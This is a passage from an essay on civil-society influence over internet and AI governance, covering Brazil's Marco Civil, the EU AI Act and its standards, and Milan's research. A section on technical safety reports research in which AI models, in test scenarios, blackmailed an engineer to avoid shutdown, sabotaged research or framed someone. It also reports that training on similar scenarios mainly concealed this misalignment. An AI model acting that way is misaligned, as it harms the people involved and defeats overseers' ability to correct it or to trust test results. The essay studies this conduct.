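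Marco Civil began as a reaction to a harsh cybercrime bill. Activists and academics opposed the bill, arguing that Brazil should define internet users' rights before defining their crimes. The Ministry of Justice took up the idea and worked with a law school in Rio de Janeiro to hold an open online consultation in 2009 and 2010, using public comments to help draft a new bill. The government sent it to Congress in 2011, where it stalled, largely because telecommunications companies objected to net neutrality, the rule that providers must treat all traffic alike. It moved again only after Snowden's documents revealed that the United States had spied on President Dilma Rousseff. She asked Congress to treat the bill as urgent and signed it in April 2014, at an international meeting on internet governance in São Paulo.

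Activists supplied the original argument, some of the content and years of public pressure. They also needed a ministry willing to open up its drafting, legislators who would carry the bill, and a scandal that gave the president her own reason to want it. Net neutrality stayed in the law, but privacy campaigners did less well because the law requires internet providers to store connection records for a year. The activist providers in Milan's European research had refused to obey this sort of obligation.

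The same leak helped both the Brazilian law and the ICANN bylaw. Activists could not control its timing, but in each case they had a proposal ready. This supports a modest version of Milan's position, in which groups do useful work for years without visible results and occasionally see much of it adopted at once. Governments therefore have little reason to expect steady influence from grassroots groups.

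### Who gets into policy forums

Milan's early research gives good reasons to doubt that grassroots groups can present proposals on the same terms as others. The organisers of the United Nations' World Summit on the Information Society (2003–2005) promised civil society "full participation". Hintz and Milan report that, in practice, the accreditation rules suited formal organisations and made no allowance for loose networks. Taking part in the preparations meant paying for flights and two weeks in an expensive Swiss city, several times a year. Civil society participants were observers and could not enter the sessions where governments took decisions. In *Azione collettiva e governance della comunicazione globale*, a companion article that also covers a Council of Europe conference on media policy, Hintz and Milan (2009) found that opportunities often went only to large, professional NGOs,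 while grassroots movements were missing.

Some of these barriers remain. In a more recent discussion, reported in Digital Watch's *Enhancing CSO participation in global digital policy processes*, participants complained about the membership fees of standards bodies and the overrepresentation of organisations from the global North.

Grants and easier registration would help, but Hintz and Milan's interviews suggest that many radical groups would still stay away. Several interviewees expected their presence to be "decorative" and to lend legitimacy to decisions companies and governments had already made. One would rather set up public internet access at a protest camp than debate governance. Consulting every member also took too long to keep up with United Nations drafts, which changed quickly. *Social Science is Police Science* (Hintz and Milan, 2010) treats staying outside as a deliberate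 strategy. This is a coherent choice, but groups that make it can hardly blame regulators alone for failing to hear them.

Milan has since turned to technical standards, the detailed specifications that let equipment and software work together. In *The Making of International Communication Standards* (2022), she and ten Oever reviewed the history of these standards from the telegraph to 5G and argued that a theory of standards must account for control over capital, practice and what counts as rational. She also leads a project on citizenship and standard-setting, according to her profile at the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research institute. A University of Amsterdam workshop on the same subject invited the public to help design a method for standards bodies to assess their effects on society. This idea directly addresses the access problem, but a standards body would have to adopt the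 method to show whether it works.

### A civil society demand in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, shows how far well-organised groups can advance their demands. In November 2021 more than 100 civil society organisations asked the EU to strengthen the Commission's draft. Their demands included a full ban on remote biometric identification (such as live facial recognition) in public places, a requirement that organisations using high-risk AI assess its effect on fundamental rights, and a right for affected people to complain.

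The European Parliament supported all three requests and then had to bargain with national governments. The final Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public, with exceptions such as finding missing people and suspects in serious crimes. It requires rights assessments mainly from public bodies and private providers of public services. Anyone may complain to a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products follow the rules. The Commission's first draft had neither the assessments nor the right to complain, so their addition is fairly good evidence of influence. *AI resistance* (2025), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, gives a different example of resistance turned into law, the Act's ban on deliberately manipulative AI. This example is weaker because the first draft already had a version of that ban.

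What the Act requires in practice depends largely on technical standards. A company that follows the official European standards for high-risk systems is presumed to comply with the law, according to *Ongoing and past projects* by ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, develop these standards through a joint committee, so a committee set up for technical questions has to decide what a product must do to protect people's rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) warned that such bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy for this, and that more seats for civil society would probably not be enough. The institute based its view on limited public information and a few experts.

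Civil society groups have put effort into this stage. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC asked the EU to rewrite its law on standardisation. ANEC set up a task force in 2025 to support consumer and civil society experts in the committee. The European Trade Union Confederation publishes the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* for people who want to follow the work, and it had reached its twelfth edition by December 2025. But when the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory examined a sample of the people setting AI standards, only 13, or 9 percent, represented civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The organisations that EU law recognises as representing consumers and workers can take part but cannot vote.

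Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It objected, among other things, that the standards bodies need not disclose who works on the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). The Commission sent a detailed reply in February 2026. The inquiry was still open on 13 May, when the Ombudsman wrote to the Commission in a letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). The campaigners had thus obtained scrutiny of the procedure, but not a change to a standard. Meanwhile, the standards were running late. The first reached public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Standardisation of the AI Act*,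 and in November the Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

For general-purpose models, thirteen independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Digital rights groups wanted the code to require developers of the most powerful models to assess discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights. The final code requires these developers to always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Risks to fundamental rights appear in a broader list that developers consider when they look for further dangers. The groups' demand was therefore partly met, but companies have much more discretion over how they treat these risks.

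The Commission gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Act gives businesses that build on these models a formal right to complain about them, and it lets a scientific panel send alerts to the Commission. A welfare claimants' group or a digital rights organisation can write to the Commission like anyone else, but it has no equivalent right under the Act. Civil society had most influence where elected politicians wrote the text, and less and less as decisions passed to technical committees, appointed experts and officials.

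### Whether the fault lies in the method or the institutions

Activists can also put pressure on companies without going through AI regulation. The HIIG article summarises a survey by Can Şimşek and Ayse Gizem Yasar, who found resistance to AI in six areas, from the creative industries to border control. Motives included lost jobs, bias and environmental damage. In *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, Molnar (2026) introduces the AI Resist List, a database she helped create. Nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from outside the rich countries that dominate most accounts of AI. Molnar doesn't claim that resistance always succeeds, and neither collection can be used to calculate a success rate, because the compilers set out to find resistance.

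The examples suggest that grassroots action is more effective when a public body has authority over the dispute. A Japanese union took IBM to a Tokyo labour commission, which had that authority, to learn what data its AI used in helping to set wages. The case ended with agreements in the union's favour. In Quilicura, a working-class municipality near Santiago in Chile, residents spent 12 hours posing as a chatbot to protest against the industry's use of local water, and answered 25,000 prompts from 68 countries. The Chilean action reached far more people, but Molnar reports no change in any company's conduct as a result.

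This suggests that institutions are the main obstacle, and so does the case of ICANN, where civil society made little progress on human rights for years and then succeeded once the organisation had to reform itself. But ICANN is an imperfect test because larger and better-funded organisations joined the campaign just as the opportunity appeared. Milan's radical server groups suggest the opposite, since they would have refused many invitations even from an open institution.

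Better evidence would come from giving the same groups different powers and comparing the results. The EU could give consumer and worker organisations a vote on some AI standards committees and leave them as advisers on others. A city could adopt the proposal in *The urban right to AI* to connect public review with the authority to change or halt a system. Both tests would need a record of each proposal, who accepted or rejected it, and why, which *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* found missing. If workable proposals were repeatedly dropped wherever a company or official made the final decision, the institutions would be at fault. Bottom-up governance itself would be at fault if groups with money, time and a vote still couldn't agree on a proposal or find anyone entitled to present it. For now, the evidence mostly points to the institutions as the problem for organised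 civil society, and to the groups' own way of working as the problem for the radical collectives that Milan first studied.

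## The distance from technical AI safety

Milan doesn't appear to have written about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or catastrophic risk, and nobody appears to have criticised her by name for neglecting technical AI safety. Her DATAGOV project deals with systems where the danger comes mostly from what officials and vendors choose to build. The objection that governance from below has little to offer technical safety therefore applies to her by inference, as it would to anyone who relies mainly on participation.

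### Whether training worked

Consulting the people a system affects can establish what it should do, but not whether training made the system do it. Developers train a language model on examples and rewards rather than writing its behaviour line by line, then test it to find out what it learned. A model can pass those tests and still behave badly in a situation they didn't cover.

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that models from several developers would sometimes, in fictional scenarios, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's efforts to train Claude out of such behaviour. The researchers first had Claude generate scenarios that resembled the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts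 in which the model had behaved well. Across three tests, for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the training answers also contained explicit ethical reasoning, and to about 1 percent with more examples.

But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on automated audits that covered other situations. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released. Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

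Another method generalized better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better on the wider audit.

Public consultation would not have helped with any of this. Hardly anyone thinks a model should blackmail engineers, so there was no disagreement about values to resolve. The problem was that the model's good behavior on the test was poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, and only people who could retrain the model and rerun the audits could find that out.

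This weakens Milan's premise that affected people know things designers miss. The HIV patients could draw on their own experience, but no group has experience of what a model will do in a situation that has never arisen. This is especially true of catastrophic risks, since nobody has lived through the disaster in question. Her democratic premise is unaffected because it doesn't depend on special knowledge.

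Affected people could still help with technical testing. Kutasov and colleagues concede that their tests cover a limited set of failures and can't rule out others. Nurses or welfare advisers could write realistic cases that the developer never trains on, which would make a good score more convincing. Someone with technical skill would still have to run the tests and judge what the results implied about what wasn't tested.

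### What technical work leaves open

Research on whether a system behaves as intended doesn't settle who gets to decide what it is for. SyRI, the Dutch fraud-scoring system, could have passed every technical test and ranked claimants exactly as officials wanted while still scoring them in secret. What counts as harm, whose values a model follows and who may deploy it are political questions that better training methods don't resolve.

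OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, accepts much of this. Its published Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why a more capable model could not work out the right rules for itself: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" on ethics and values. The company also acknowledges that a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, which gives the sceptics some support.

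In the Anthropic experiments, the researchers produced the advice conversations using Claude's constitution, the company's written statement of how Claude should act and why. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without it, the misconduct rate on the tests was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. If a company's document can influence a model's conduct in situations far from its training examples, the political question of who writes it becomes more pressing. Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare constitutions by different authors, so their results can't show whether one written with the public would work as well.

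### Public input at AI companies

Anthropic had made a comparison of that kind in 2023, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it recruited about 1,000 American adults to help choose principles for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half, and trained a model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test.

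This is fairly good evidence that a company can train a model on principles the public helped to choose without making it less capable. It doesn't show that the public controlled the result, because the researchers removed duplicates, merged statements and reworded them into principles they could train a model on. They also tested a chatbot's answers, not how an agent behaves under pressure, where Anthropic later found the blackmail. The effect on products was small. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

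Even an exercise of this size was unusual at the time. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023, nine of them practitioners at companies developing AI. They found that participation was expensive, that nobody inside companies was clearly responsible for it, and that it gave participants no power over decisions. The method interviewees mentioned most often was consulting outsiders, who were generally experts rather than members of the public. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Another wanted to do more participatory work but considered it less urgent than making language models truthful, which suggests that participation and technical safety can compete for the same resources.

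Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations to obtain this small sample, and many of those who accepted were already interested in ethical or participatory AI. Companies without such people probably did even less.

OpenAI has since run its own exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

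The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI notes that the model doing the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences, so it could have matched participants partly by predicting what people like. OpenAI also chose the prompts.

Staff and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI said that changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the firmest limits. Some caution was arguably reasonable, because participants judged individual answers and did not have to consider, for instance, whether a permissive rule would allow someone to target political persuasion at millions of people. A longer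 process could have had participants discuss such trade-offs, but OpenAI left that to future work.

Neither company asked participants whether to release a model, or to whom. Both exercises therefore stayed under the "participatory ceiling" that Suresh and colleagues described, where outsiders contribute but the developer still makes the decisions.

OpenAI still writes the Spec. Anyone on its staff can propose changes, and people from several departments approve the final version. The company says public feedback has led to many changes since the first edition in 2024. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says this was because models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.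 The company also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It is unclear whether public input shaped this revision.

The new structure may make public influence harder, because choosing one of four answers gives OpenAI little guidance on how a model should weigh harm against human agency in a case nobody has written down. The structure also strengthens the technical objection, since OpenAI now depends more on its models to apply broad values correctly in unfamiliar situations.

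### How far apart the research fields are

Academic research has a similar division. AI ethics includes many of Milan's topics, such as discrimination and accountability, while AI safety covers alignment and the reliability of models. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often people in the two fields work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and mapped who had written with whom.

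Among safety and ethics authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within the same group. Five or fewer steps of co-authorship connected 16.9 percent of safety-ethics author pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random. The separation is real, but the second comparison suggests it is moderate.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields. The figure was still 52.9 percent when the field labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific authors who connect everybody, and would appear between almost any two groups in the network. Just over half of the authors used terms from both keyword lists, which doesn't fit well with the idea of two sealed communities.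 Co-authorship data don't show whether researchers read each other's work, and the study left out preprints, where much safety research first appears.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study. They used 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, laboratories and individual researchers. One author classified every paper by its title and abstract. Ethics researchers often used participatory methods, which were "almost completely absent" from safety. Safety researchers had ways to monitor a model's written reasoning that ethics researchers had not adopted.

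No other study measures the distance between Milan's approach and technical safety so directly. The method probably exaggerates the distance a little, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into the field, and because an abstract may not mention a consultation that the paper describes. They also found considerable overlap. Ethics and safety researchers both worry about opaque models, misleading benchmarks and weak governance, and try to work out what people value. Ethics researchers look for ways to draw out diverse values, while safety researchers train models on people's choices and feedback.

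Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had already argued for a broader view of safety in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They searched two scholarly databases in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers and kept 383 papers after screening. The largest group dealt with systems that fail on noisy or unusual data. Others covered hostile attacks, poor monitoring and unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, which seems to draw on the same review, adds that very few papers explicitly addressed extinction and that about two-thirds proposed or tested a remedy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older engineering work on aircraft and medicines, and that defining it by existential risk shuts out people who care about safety for other reasons.

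Their review is good evidence about peer-reviewed work up to 2023, but it covers little of the company research where much alignment work now appears. It also supports Milan's position less than its title suggests, because a field can include more kinds of engineer without giving affected people a say. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) supports her position better, because it counts work on bias, misinformation and privacy as safety research and proposes judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. Milan's research on welfare scoring would qualify under that definition, although being classed as safety research wouldn't give her a way to check whether a model's training had worked.

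### Real disputes and separate problems

Much of the distance comes from a division of labour. A researcher who studies how Colombia selects households for welfare and one who tests whether an AI agent will resort to blackmail study different questions, and each could accept all of the other's findings.

Milan's approach and technical AI safety may still compete for money and attention. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", in which critics of AI safety say that speculation about future catastrophe draws resources away from people AI already harms. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a model. The experience with public constitutions partly answers that complaint, since Anthropic did turn public statements into training material, but it doesn't settle how to divide a research budget.

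When a system treats people badly, safety researchers usually look for a mistake in its training objective, whereas ethics researchers look at the inequalities in its data and in the institution using it. The first diagnosis leads to retraining the system, while the second may lead to withdrawing it. For a system like SyRI, Milan would want withdrawal considered from the start.

Milan's objection to building systems by trial and error conflicts more directly with current practice. OpenAI lists "iterative" deployment, which means releasing models and revising its approach as it learns from their use, among its main goals. A safety researcher could argue in its defence that no set of tests covers every situation, so some faults will appear only in use, but this doesn't address Milan's concern about redress. More testing would reduce the number of faults, but someone would still have to decide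 who bears the consequences of those that remain.
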